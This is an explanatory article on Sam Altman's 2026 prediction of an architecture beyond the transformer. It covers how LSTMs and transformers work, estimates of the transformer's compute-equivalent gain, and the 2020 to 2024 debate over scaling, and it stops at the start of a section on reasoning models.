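# Sam Altman's 2026 prediction of an AI architecture beyond the transformer

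## What Altman said in 2026

In February 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told students at Stanford University that he would bet "there is another new architecture to find", and that it would be "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". He added that "you finally have models that are smart enough to help" with the research. An architecture is the plan, fixed before training, for which computations a neural network performs and how information passes between them. The transformer is the architecture behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and nearly every other large language model. LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one step at a time, were the usual choice for language until researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017.

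Smith's *Sam Altman Predicts Next 'Transformer-Level' Architecture Breakthrough* has the fullest transcription of the two sentences, but the news site gentic.news published it with the label "AI-Generated", so it would be weak evidence on its own. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* both quote the first sentence in almost the same words. The versions differ only in minor wording, such as an extra "like" or a gain "to" LSTMs instead of "over" LSTMs. In all of them, Altman bets that the architecture exists but hasn't been found yet. Marcus's excerpt also includes Altman saying that he would go and look for "a mega breakthrough".

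Altman was answering interviewers who had reportedly asked which subfield of AI today resembles OpenAI in 2016, undervalued but capable of sudden success. His answer was closer to career advice than to a company announcement, since he was telling young programmers where an overlooked opportunity might lie. He did not claim that OpenAI or anyone else had found the architecture, as Marcus also noted, and none of the transcriptions includes a date for it. By 15 March, gentic.news' *Sam Altman Teases 'Massive Upgrade' AI Architecture* (2026) was reporting that a new architecture "is coming", a stronger claim than Altman's bet that there is one to find.

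### The talk and its date

Altman made the prediction at TreeHacks, a 36-hour programming contest that Stanford students run every year. He gave the opening keynote, according to Stanford's *TreeHacks 12*. The talk almost certainly took place on Friday 13 February 2026. The student newspaper's main report, The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026), puts it on Saturday evening, but according to The Stanford Daily's *12th annual TreeHacks awards $500,000 in prizes* (2026), three student organisers interviewed him at "Friday night's opening ceremony". The contest's timetable supports Friday. The sponsor Fetch.ai, in *TreeHacks 2026*, listed the ceremony for 6:30 that evening, and TreeHacks told contestants that they could start building at 9:30, so an opening on Saturday evening would have come nearly a day into the contest.

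One of the organisers had invited Altman to the informal event by direct message while interning at OpenAI. Thijs Simonian, one of the three interviewers, told The Stanford Daily that they went through their questions with Altman beforehand, and that he told them to ignore his communications staff and ask whatever they liked. Altman had therefore probably heard the question about the next OpenAI before he went on stage, so his casual answer may not have been entirely improvised.

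The Stanford Daily's report of the talk, printed that weekend, does not mention architectures. The remark spread a month later, in mid-March, when clips from a video of the talk circulated on social media. Two passages in the video match the newspaper's report of the February event: Altman's promise to the second-year students and his defence of OpenAI's spending. Marcus read the remark as a concession that scaling alone will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and by 16 March AI the News That's Fit to Prompt had run that reading as a headline, *Sam Altman Concedes Scaling Alone Won't Reach AGI* (2026).

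### Changing a design and enlarging it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, puts those numbers through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and ends with a probability for every token that might come next. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain, mostly the ones it multiplies by. They start out random. During training, the model predicts the next token of some real text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and nudges every parameter in the direction that would have improved the prediction. For a large model, this repeats over trillions of tokens. This first and usually largest stage of training is called pretraining. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model.

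Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters, data or compute while keeping the basic method. Developers can scale pretraining by using a bigger model and more text. They can also scale reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Finally, they can scale inference, the running of the finished model, by letting it work through more steps before it answers.

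A toy example illustrates the difference between scaling and changing the architecture. Suppose a small network predicts the next word from only the last three words. After "The keys to the old cabinet", it has to predict "is" or "are". The correct verb depends on "keys", but the network's input is only "the old cabinet", so it will tend to give "is" a higher probability.

Suppose each word enters as 100 numbers, so that 300 numbers feed a middle layer of 200 units. Each unit multiplies each number by a separate parameter, which makes 60,000 parameters between the input and that layer. An engineer could scale the network by widening the layer to 400 units, which would take 120,000 parameters there and about twice the compute per word, but keep the same architecture. The larger network would predict better in many sentences because it can store finer patterns about runs of three words, but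 it still wouldn't get the verb right in the cabinet sentence. Rewiring the network so that every earlier word can feed into the prediction would make a new architecture. With suitable training, that network can get the verb right, possibly with no more parameters than before.

The example was chosen to have a limit that no amount of enlargement can remove. Many design changes only save compute. For instance, a rewired network might make exactly the same predictions as the 400-unit network with half the arithmetic, but anyone with twice the compute could do without it. Researchers measure such savings as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. In this case the gain is 2. The measure doesn't work for the cabinet sentence, because the three-word network couldn't get it right with any amount of compute.

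Altman's comparison with transformers and LSTMs indicates how large a gain he expected, but he did not say what kind. He could have meant the same abilities at a lower price, abilities that the older design could not reach, or some mixture of the two.

### What else he said

In the rest of the talk, Altman sounded confident in the current course. He said that students then in their second year of college would "graduate into a world with AGI in it". A second-year student in February 2026 would normally graduate around the middle of 2028. He expected companies to begin "hiring AI coworkers" within two years and said that science would be automated. The Stanford Daily described AGI as AI that learns and applies knowledge at least as well as people do. Altman seems to have come closest to defining it himself when he described a hypothetical system that makes better decisions than a human president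 or chief executive, a much higher bar than competence at ordinary office work. He asked whether society would accept being led by such a system.

If AGI had to wait for the new architecture, researchers would have to discover it, test it at growing sizes and train a full model within about 28 months. Somebody who believes that AI is about to speed up research might think that feasible, so the timetable does not rule out this reading. But Altman gave a date for AGI and none for the architecture, which more naturally suggests that he expected AGI with or without it.

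He also described OpenAI's history in terms of scaling. The founders had "this one idea", he said: "Scaling deep learning seems to matter." (Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers.) They planned to push that idea as far as it would go. He recalled the bet on more compute and larger models as "incredibly unpopular" in 2014, the year before OpenAI's founding, when many researchers thought that AGI was a century away and that existing approaches would level off. He said that "miracle after miracle" followed, and that at some point it felt like discovering a new law of physics. GPT-2, OpenAI's second language model, from 2019, convinced him. On his first night with it, he said, it did something he had never known a computer to do. He was mostly describing the scaling of pretraining; the other two kinds became prominent later.

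GPT-2 was a transformer, and OpenAI's great success with scaling came after a change to that architecture, which Altman now uses as his standard of comparison. This makes it harder to contrast his belief in scaling with his bet on new designs. Someone can believe that scaling works and that it works better on some designs than on others, and everything Altman said that evening is consistent with both beliefs.

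Investment was still going into scale. The Stanford Daily's coverage of the talk cited a September 2025 Reuters report that OpenAI had raised its projected cash burn through 2029 to about $115 billion. Altman defended the spending by arguing that if a company can spend a billion dollars in one year to make three billion in the next, "there's a lot of capital in the world that wants to do that". His argument concerns demand for AI and doesn't depend on which architecture the data centres run.

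Altman was blunter at a later appearance at Stanford, where he said that betting against the scaling of large language models "feels quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He was replying to critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who has called these models a dead end. As evidence that language models can produce new knowledge, Altman pointed to a mathematical conjecture that an OpenAI model had recently disproved. He allowed that world models, which predict how an environment will change, matter for robotics. He also said that language models "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks that call for good judgement. In that account, he did not say whether overcoming this weakness would require more scaling or a different design.

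### Whether it exists, and whether AGI needs it

Does an architecture exist that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM? And does AGI need one?

Altman bet that a much better architecture than the transformer exists. Whether the transformer itself can reach AGI is a separate question. A much better architecture may exist even if the transformer, given enough compute, gets to AGI anyway. Or the transformer may fall short, and nobody may ever find a design that goes further.

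Some invented numbers show how the two connect. Suppose the transformer would reach AGI with 1,000 times the compute of today's largest training run, and a new architecture with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 would need only 100 times. If companies can pay for 1,000 times, the new architecture saves them a great deal of money, but AGI does not need it. If they can pay for only 100 times, AGI needs it in practice, though not in principle. If the transformer resembles the three-word network and there is some ability it cannot acquire at any size, AGI needs a new architecture in the strictest sense. People who say that scaling "won't get us there" do not always make clear whether they mean that it would be too expensive or that it would fail at any size, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

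Whether a better architecture than the transformer exists and whether AGI requires one are separate questions, and different evidence would settle them. To test whether a new design is better, researchers can train it and a transformer with equal compute and compare the results, ideally at several sizes, since an advantage in small models may shrink in large ones. A clear win for the new design would prove Altman right about a better architecture, but it would reveal little about whether AGI requires one. That depends on whether transformers keep improving on the abilities AGI requires as developers scale them. If a transformer reached AGI, it would show that no successor was necessary, though Altman could still be right that a better architecture exists.

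Both questions are somewhat imprecise. The answer to the second depends on the definition of AGI, since a machine that outdoes every president is further off than one that can do most office jobs. The answer to the first depends on what counts as "new". Engineers have altered the transformer in many ways since 2017 and still call it a transformer, so a model that keeps some of its layers and replaces the rest could be called a successor or a revision. Altman gave no rule for telling them apart. He did specify the size of the gain by comparing it to the gain of transformers over LSTMs, so his prediction is only as definite as the measurement of that earlier gain.

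## How transformers replaced LSTMs, and how big the gain was

Estimates of the transformer's savings in training compute over the LSTM range from about 7-fold to several hundredfold. Some of that spread is ordinary uncertainty, but some probably arises because the transformer's advantage seems to grow as developers use more compute. The cause is a difference in how the two architectures use text they have already processed.

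### How an LSTM reads

An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries two lists of numbers from each step to the next. The cell state, c, is its memory. The hidden state, h, is the part of that memory that the rest of the network can use, for instance to predict the next token. At step t, the LSTM takes xₜ, the numbers for the new token, and hₜ₋₁, the previous hidden state, and computes the following:

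| Equation | Result |
|---|---|
| fₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁) | Forget gate: how much of each old memory entry to keep |
| iₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂) | Input gate: how much new content to write |
| zₜ = tanh(W₃xₜ + U₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃) | Candidate: the new content itself |
| cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × zₜ | New cell state |
| oₜ = σ(W₄xₜ + U₄hₜ₋₁ + b₄) | Output gate: how much of each entry to pass on |
| hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ) | New hidden state |

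W, U and b are parameters. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so a gate works like a row of dials, one for each memory entry. The function tanh squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1, and × multiplies two lists entry by entry.

Suppose a trained LSTM uses one memory entry to track whether the subject is plural, and it reads "The keys to the old cabinet". At "keys", the input gate and the candidate for that entry are both about 0.95, so the entry becomes about 0.9. Over the next four words, the input gate stays near 0 and the forget gate stays at 0.95. The entry shrinks to 0.9 × 0.95⁴, or about 0.73, which is still large enough to favour "are" over "is". After a hundred words at that rate, less than 1% of it would be left. Training can push the forget gate closer to 1 to make the entry last longer. This control over forgetting made LSTMs better than earlier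 recurrent networks (networks that feed their own output back in at the next step).

The gates don't enlarge the LSTM's memory. An LSTM with 1,000 memory entries stores the past in 1,000 numbers, whether it has read ten words or ten thousand. New content has to replace or blend with old content before the later text shows which details matter.

The other limit is speed. An LSTM has to run its steps in order, because the 500th hidden state depends on the 499th, which depends on the 498th. The chips that train neural networks are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once, but a single text gives an LSTM too few to do at each step. Engineers can process many texts at once, but *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that long texts take up so much of a chip's memory that fewer of them fit. According to *xLSTM*, which describes a later redesign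 of the LSTM, the original network's limitations opened the way for transformers in language modelling.

### How a transformer reads

Translation researchers had found a way around the memory limit before 2017. They added attention to their networks, which let a network look back over the whole source sentence while writing each word of the translation. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015), adding attention raised one English-to-German system's BLEU score by 2.8 points, to 16.8. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100. But the underlying networks in such systems still read in order. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani and his colleagues, most of them at Google, removed the recurrent part and built the whole network around attention.

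A transformer layer multiplies each token's numbers by three sets of parameters to produce three new lists: a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what kind of other token would be relevant to this one. The key encodes what kind of token this is, for matching against queries, and the value holds the content to pass along. To score how relevant one token is to another, the layer multiplies the first token's query by the second token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds up all the values in proportion to those weights. With the queries, keys and values of a whole text stacked into tables Q, K and V, that is one formula:

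Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In the cabinet sentence, the transformer predicts the verb from the position of "cabinet". Suppose the query at that position scores 3 against "keys", 1 against "cabinet" itself and 0 against each of the other four words. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives "keys" a weight of about 75%, "cabinet" 10% and the others about 4% each. The result is mostly the value for "keys", so the information that the subject is plural reaches "cabinet" in one step, however many words separate them.

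Distance can still weaken the link between words. With 500 more words in between, each scoring 0, the weight on "keys" would drop to about 4% unless its score rose too. Vaswani and colleagues recognised this blurring and countered it by running eight sets of queries, keys and values in each layer, so that different sets could pick out different things. After attention, each token passes separately through a small ordinary network. Since the attention formula ignores word order, they also added numbers to each token to mark its position.

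Training can run in parallel because the full training text is available from the start. The chip computes the queries, keys and values for all the tokens together, then computes all the scores in one large multiplication. To stop the model from copying the token it has to predict, the program sets every score that points to a later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. The layers still run one after another, but there are only a few dozen of them even when the text has thousands of tokens. This parallelism doesn't help when the trained model generates text, because it can't process a token it hasn't yet produced.

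Transformer training soon became much faster. Vaswani and colleagues needed three and a half days on one machine with eight chips to train their larger model. A year later, *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reported training the same design on 16 machines in 85 minutes, with a slightly higher score on English-to-German translation. The training text had also changed somewhat, so the comparison isn't exact. But an LSTM would have been much harder to spread across machines.

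### The price of attention

When every token is scored against every other, the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens needs a million scores for each set of queries and keys in each layer, and one ten times as long needs 100 million, a hundred times as many. Skipping the scores between each token and later ones would roughly halve both numbers, leaving the ratio about the same.

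In 2017, it hardly mattered that the computation in attention grows with the square of the text's length. "Attention Is All You Need" estimates that the computation grows with n²·d in an attention layer and with n·d² in a recurrent layer, where n is the number of tokens in the text and d is the number of values that represent each token. Attention therefore takes less computation when n is smaller than d. The paper's smaller model had a d of 512, and few sentences have that many tokens.

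The extra computation that attention needs for longer texts still mattered little for the first large language models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for the number of operations a transformer performs per token. By that formula, the operations that depend on text length come to about n/(12d) of all the others, where n is the length in tokens and d is the width of the model. For the largest GPT-2, with a d of 1,600 and a text of 1,024 tokens, that is 5%. With the same d, it would be about half at 10,000 tokens and about five times as much as all the others at 100,000. The LSTM's fixed-size memory was a weakness in 2017, but it looks more attractive for very long texts, and many later designs are attempts to bring some of it back.

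### The translation results of 2017

The transformer was first tested on translation from English into German and French. The table gives the BLEU scores and training compute (in units of 10¹⁸ operations) that Vaswani and colleagues reported. GNMT was Google's existing translator, an LSTM with attention added, and ConvS2S used convolution, which combines neighbouring words. An ensemble pools the predictions of separately trained models.

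| System | German BLEU | German compute | French BLEU | French compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, single model | 24.6 | 23 | 39.92 | 140 |
| GNMT, ensemble | 26.30 | 180 | 41.16 | 1,100 |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | 77 | 41.29 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, smaller | 27.3 | 3.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, larger | 28.4 | 23 | 41.8 | 23 |

The most direct comparison with an LSTM is the single GNMT model. In German translation, the smaller transformer beat it with a seventh of the compute. In French, the smaller transformer did worse, but the larger one beat it with a sixth. Because the winning transformers also scored higher, the compute-equivalent gain was at least about sevenfold in German and sixfold in French. Tom Davidson and colleagues introduced this measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They estimate it in the same way, by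 finding an improved model that beats an unimproved one trained with more compute and taking the ratio of the two amounts of compute.

Against the GNMT ensembles, the ratio is about 50 in both languages. This probably overstates what the architecture contributed, because ensembles use a lot of extra compute to gain a point or two. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimate of 20 to 50 times on the same results, but uses the training compute for ensembles of ConvS2S, a convolutional model. That estimate is often relevant to the transformer's importance, but it is weak evidence about LSTMs in particular.

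### Where the LSTM falls behind

Kaplan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison for language modelling. They trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, with the same context of 1,024 tokens, and measured the loss. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. A loss of 3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5%.

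LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of the context as well as transformers did. But transformers' predictions kept improving with more text to draw on, and LSTMs fell behind within the first few hundred tokens. This is what we would expect if the LSTM's fixed-size memory were the main problem, since there is little to forget early in a text. The measured gain therefore depends on the length of the test texts.

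### A lower curve or a steeper one

Kaplan and colleagues are better known for another result. Across a range of compute that spans a factor of about 100 million, the loss of their transformers followed a power law:

L = a·C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the compute used for pretraining, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. When model size was well matched to the compute, α was about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is an 11% cut. A loss of 3 would fall to about 2.67, and the typical probability of the right token would rise from 5% to 7%. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why the law held and expected the loss to level off eventually, but companies could use the law to predict how much a larger training run would lower the loss, and a good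 deal of investment followed.

A new architecture can improve on this law by lowering a or raising α. Its compute-equivalent gain is C(old)/C(new), the ratio of the compute the two designs need to reach the same loss. If a new design lowers a by 10% and leaves α at 0.05, the old design needs (1/0.9)²⁰, or about 8, times as much compute to match it, whatever the model's size. Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that even a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute.

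Raising α makes the gain depend on scale. Suppose a new design has an α of 0.06 and only matches the old one at some small budget. With 1,000 times that budget its gain is about 4, and with a million times it is about 16. Someone who tested it only at the small budget would conclude it was useless. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a constant gain as sliding a line sideways and a gain that depends on scale as tilting it. Much of the disagreement about the size of the transformer's gain comes down to whether the transformer slid the line or tilted it.

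### What later studies measured

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected published losses for 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks such as LSTMs, on two standard collections of test text. They then fitted a formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters, the amount of data and the publication date, with an extra factor for transformers. They estimated that using a transformer lowers the reducible part of the loss by 4.6%, which is equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7 times.

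The formula applies the same 4.6% at every scale, which shifts the line without changing its slope. The estimated gain therefore hardly changes with scale, from 6.6 times at 10²² operations to 7.2 times at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues also did not control for context length, and acknowledged that longer contexts might favour the transformer more. They cite a much higher figure from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found in 2020 that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute, but that comparison also includes three years of other improvements.

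In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both architectures on the same web text and fitted a separate slope to each. They first subtracted 1.9 from every loss, their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, which is one reason their exponents are higher than Kaplan's. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer, so each tenfold increase in compute removed about 14% of the LSTM's remaining loss and about 19% of the transformer's.

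In their fits, the transformer has the worse a, 86.2 against the LSTM's 39.7, so its advantage comes entirely from the steeper slope. The fitted lines cross near 10¹³ operations, a very small training run, and below that the LSTM would be the better choice. Above it, the exponents imply that the gain grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI reports a measured gain of 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶.

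Gundlach and colleagues also tested a transformer with older components, close to the original 2017 design. Its α was 0.089, so nearly all of the steepening came with that design. At 2017 levels of compute, they extrapolated a gain of about 91 times from switching from LSTMs to transformers, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. At 2023 levels, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, their estimate was 352 times. On a logarithmic scale, the switch makes up 72% of the progress in training methods that they could account for.

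The figure of 352 is an extrapolation, however. The LSTMs in the experiment had at most about 20 million parameters and, as Epoch AI points out, used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the line by a factor of more than 100,000. Over that distance, a small error in the slope causes a large error in the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the total gain from all improvements at 3,360 times, but when they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they anchored the line differently, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The total also differs between versions of the work, and their abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, gave 6,930 times for the same period.

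The experiment's set-up might favour either architecture. The texts were only 128 tokens long, which hides the transformer's advantage on later tokens. But the LSTM learned from stretches of only 32 tokens at a time, which may have kept it from using its memory well. Gundlach and colleagues concede that more careful tuning might improve how LSTMs scale. Researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and have done very little of the same work on LSTMs.

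The two studies disagree less than their headline numbers suggest. The gains of roughly 6 to 26 times that Gundlach and colleagues measured directly fall within Ho and colleagues' confidence interval, and the translation results are compatible with both. The experiments are better evidence than the collected results on whether the gain changes with model size, because they held the data constant. The gain is therefore probably larger in large models than in small ones. Any estimate of how much larger is close to guesswork, and that may not change, since there is little reason to spend a modern training budget on an ordinary LSTM.

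### What "as big a gain" would mean

Ho and colleagues estimated that better training methods halve the compute needed for a given loss about every 8.4 months. At that pace, a gain of 7 equals about two years of ordinary progress, and a gain of 352 about six. An architecture with a gain of 10 over the best current transformers would at least match the transformer's own gain if that was 7, but would fall far short of it if it was 352.

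A fair version of Altman's target would measure each architecture's gain at the compute available when it appeared. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the transformer's gain over the LSTM was then a factor of roughly 90. An equal successor would need a gain of roughly 90 over the best transformer at the compute budgets of today's largest pretraining runs. If it also steepened the scaling line as much as the transformer did, it would raise α by about 40%, from 0.093 to about 0.13 in the units Gundlach and colleagues use.

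A new architecture has to be compared with today's transformers, not with the LSTM or the original transformer. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that run only part of the network for each token. The advantage of these models over LSTMs appears to grow by about 63% a year, only because training runs get bigger, while on the same assumptions their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2 times. A company could therefore publish a rising curve for a new design by comparing it with an old one, without gaining anything on its competitors.

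By this standard, no change since 2017 clearly qualifies. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the combined gain from all other improvements to the core learning method since 2018 at perhaps 10-fold, though it relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues. Mixture-of-experts may come closest. Forethought cites studies that find it gives a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, the latter growing with compute, rather than the constant 2-fold gain. People still generally regard mixture-of-experts models as transformers.

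A test of a new architecture against a well-tuned transformer should use long contexts and several compute budgets. If the new architecture's advantage grew with compute as fast as the transformer's did over the LSTM, it should increase about 14 times over a thousandfold increase in compute, so it would show up without a giant training run. Researchers would also have to report training time and the cost of running the model, because operation counts leave out the parallel training that made the transformer so practical.

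Such a test would miss any gain in reinforcement learning. According to Forethought, no one has a clean curve relating compute to gain there, so an architecture that mainly helped models learn from attempting tasks could be a very large advance and still look ordinary on the test.

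## What scaling delivered and who doubted it, 2020 to 2025

In the years after GPT-2, OpenAI tested how far it could get by enlarging one architecture. The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, released in 2020 with nearly the same design, had 175 billion, and it could do things nobody had specifically trained it to do, such as adding three-digit numbers and unscrambling words. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 but kept its size secret. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing would earn 25%, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%.

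### The Chinchilla correction

Early in this growth, developers used compute inefficiently by making models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Kaplan and colleagues, who found the power law relating loss to compute, had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the compute. For the models of that time, this meant roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had been trained on fewer than two.

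Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The term with N is the loss added because the model is finite, and the term with D is the loss added because the text is finite.

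DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. By the formula, its limited size added 0.05 to its loss and its limited training text added 0.25, so most of the avoidable loss came from having too little text. With about the same compute, the team then trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The loss due to size rose to 0.08, but the loss due to limited text fell to 0.16, which lowered the total from 1.99 to 1.94. Despite the small drop in loss, Chinchilla scored nearly 68% on MMLU against Gopher's 60%, and it was much cheaper to run because it was a quarter of the size. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the data and got different constants, but they confirmed the advice to increase model size and training text together.

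Chinchilla also changed how much text developers needed to scale pretraining. With a hundred times the compute, they would now want about ten times as much text, but the web has a limited amount of good text.

### Marcus's wall

A few weeks before the Chinchilla paper, Marcus argued against relying on scale in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He made several separate claims, and some have held up better than others, though people usually remember the title.

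Marcus first questioned deep learning's reliability. He argued that it recognises patterns, which is good enough for tagging photographs but dangerous when a mistake can kill someone. He described a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road, a scene unlike those in its training data. GPT-3 made similar mistakes with text. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave it a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued it with "drink it. You are now dead."

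Later models fixed most of the specific mistakes Marcus collected, but the general complaint lasted longer. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, agreed on the company's podcast that its newest model still sometimes made up an answer when it should have declined to answer.

Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws showed that larger models predict words better. Marcus also objected that predicting words is not comprehension, and that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He was right on both counts, but neither point lets us predict when the improvement will stop. In practice, models' exam scores rose as their word prediction improved, though what exams measure is open to dispute.

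His boldest claim was that the limits might already be close. He cited DeepMind's report on Gopher, in which a larger model brought little benefit on some measures of toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Chinchilla weakened this evidence within the month. It was trained with the same compute as Gopher but scored about 44% to Gopher's 30% on a test of truthfulness, with no worked examples. Its toxicity was nearly the same as Gopher's. So at least some of what looked like a limit of scaling came from training a very large model on too little text.

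Marcus's remedy was to bring back symbol manipulation, the approach behind ordinary software, and combine it with neural networks. A program that stores the rule x = y + 2 will give the right x for any y, whereas a neural network has to learn the pattern from examples and may fail on unfamiliar ones. His best recent example was a 2021 contest in NetHack, which generates a new dungeon for every game. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by about three to one. He also pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which paired neural networks with a classical search through possible moves.

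It's hard to say who won this part of the argument. By 2025, language models routinely wrote and ran programs to do arithmetic, and Marcus could fairly call that the kind of hybrid he had asked for. But the symbolic part was in the tools, and the network that controlled their use was still a transformer with no symbolic machinery built into it.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, joined the argument that June. Marcus had offered to bet that he and Davis would find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed, but he disputed what the failures would show.

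Alexander wrote that GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion. The human brain might have the equivalent of 100 trillion, an estimate he called irresponsible. On those figures, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than a brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. He couldn't see how this progression could show that a larger model of the same kind would never reason as well as a person. He asked why a later GPT should not solve 100% of all reasoning problems if GPT-2 could solve 20% and GPT-3 could solve 40%.

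Alexander also doubted that the mistakes revealed a missing faculty, such as the model of the world that Marcus said GPT lacked. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. The child made mistakes too, and nobody would say that a five-year-old is missing part of the brain. Alexander suspected that enough pattern-matching turns into a world model.

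One child is a small sample, and scores of 20% and 40% are compatible with a curve that flattens at 60%. Alexander knew this, and described himself as close to 50-50 on whether scaling alone could produce human-like reasoning. He objected to Marcus treating the question as settled.

He also published forecasts. He gave a 90% chance that AGI, when it comes, will descend in some important way from the deep learning that produced GPT-3, but only a 40% chance that it will arrive without another paradigm shift. So one of the best-known defenders of scaling thought another shift would more likely than not be needed. His definition of "no paradigm shift" allowed AGI to differ from the AI of 2022 about as much as that AI differed from the AI of 2015, and the transformer was invented between those years. By that standard, an architectural change as large as the one Altman bet on in 2026 might not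 count as a paradigm shift.

### Altman at Cambridge

Altman mocked Marcus's essay on Twitter in April 2022, but on 1 November 2023 he expressed a view that sounded rather like it to students at the University of Cambridge. When one asked whether further scaling of large language models would lead to AGI, he replied, "I think we need another breakthrough", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI*. He said OpenAI could and should keep climbing its current hill, and that the peak was "still pretty far away". He allowed that everything else might emerge if OpenAI pushed extremely far, but "within reason" he did not expect language models to acquire something he regarded as critical to general intelligence.

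He said, for example, that a system that can't discover new physics isn't a superintelligence, and he doubted that training a model to imitate human text would produce one. He said OpenAI's "next quest" would be to work out what to add to a language model so that it could make such discoveries.

At Cambridge, Altman said that general intelligence would probably need something beyond bigger language models. This was a plainer concession than his 2026 bet at Stanford that a better architecture exists. He did not say at Cambridge that the missing piece was an architecture, and it could have been a new way to train the existing network.

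Critics took Altman's answer as agreement with their own views, although he had not said that anything was about to run out. Marcus interpreted it as "Deep learning is hitting a wall", and Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, interpreted it as diminishing returns from scaling this kind of model. In 2022, LeCun had ridiculed the idea of a wall. By February 2023 he was calling language models an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI, according to Hermiston Herald's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that ChatGPT is not the way* (2023).

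Marcus and Altman still disagreed as much as before about what the field should do. In *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, Marcus called Altman's remark his own "sweetest vindication" and urged the field to stop pursuing its current approach, which Altman had just promised to continue. Marcus conceded in a comment on the post that Altman was "not really full Gary Marcus", but he still saw a big change.

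### Reasoning models

About a year later, the returns from pretraining did seem to weaken. Reuters reported in November 2024 that the leading laboratories had met delays and disappointing results in trying to beat GPT-4, then well over a year old. It quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI), as saying that everyone was "looking for the next thing".

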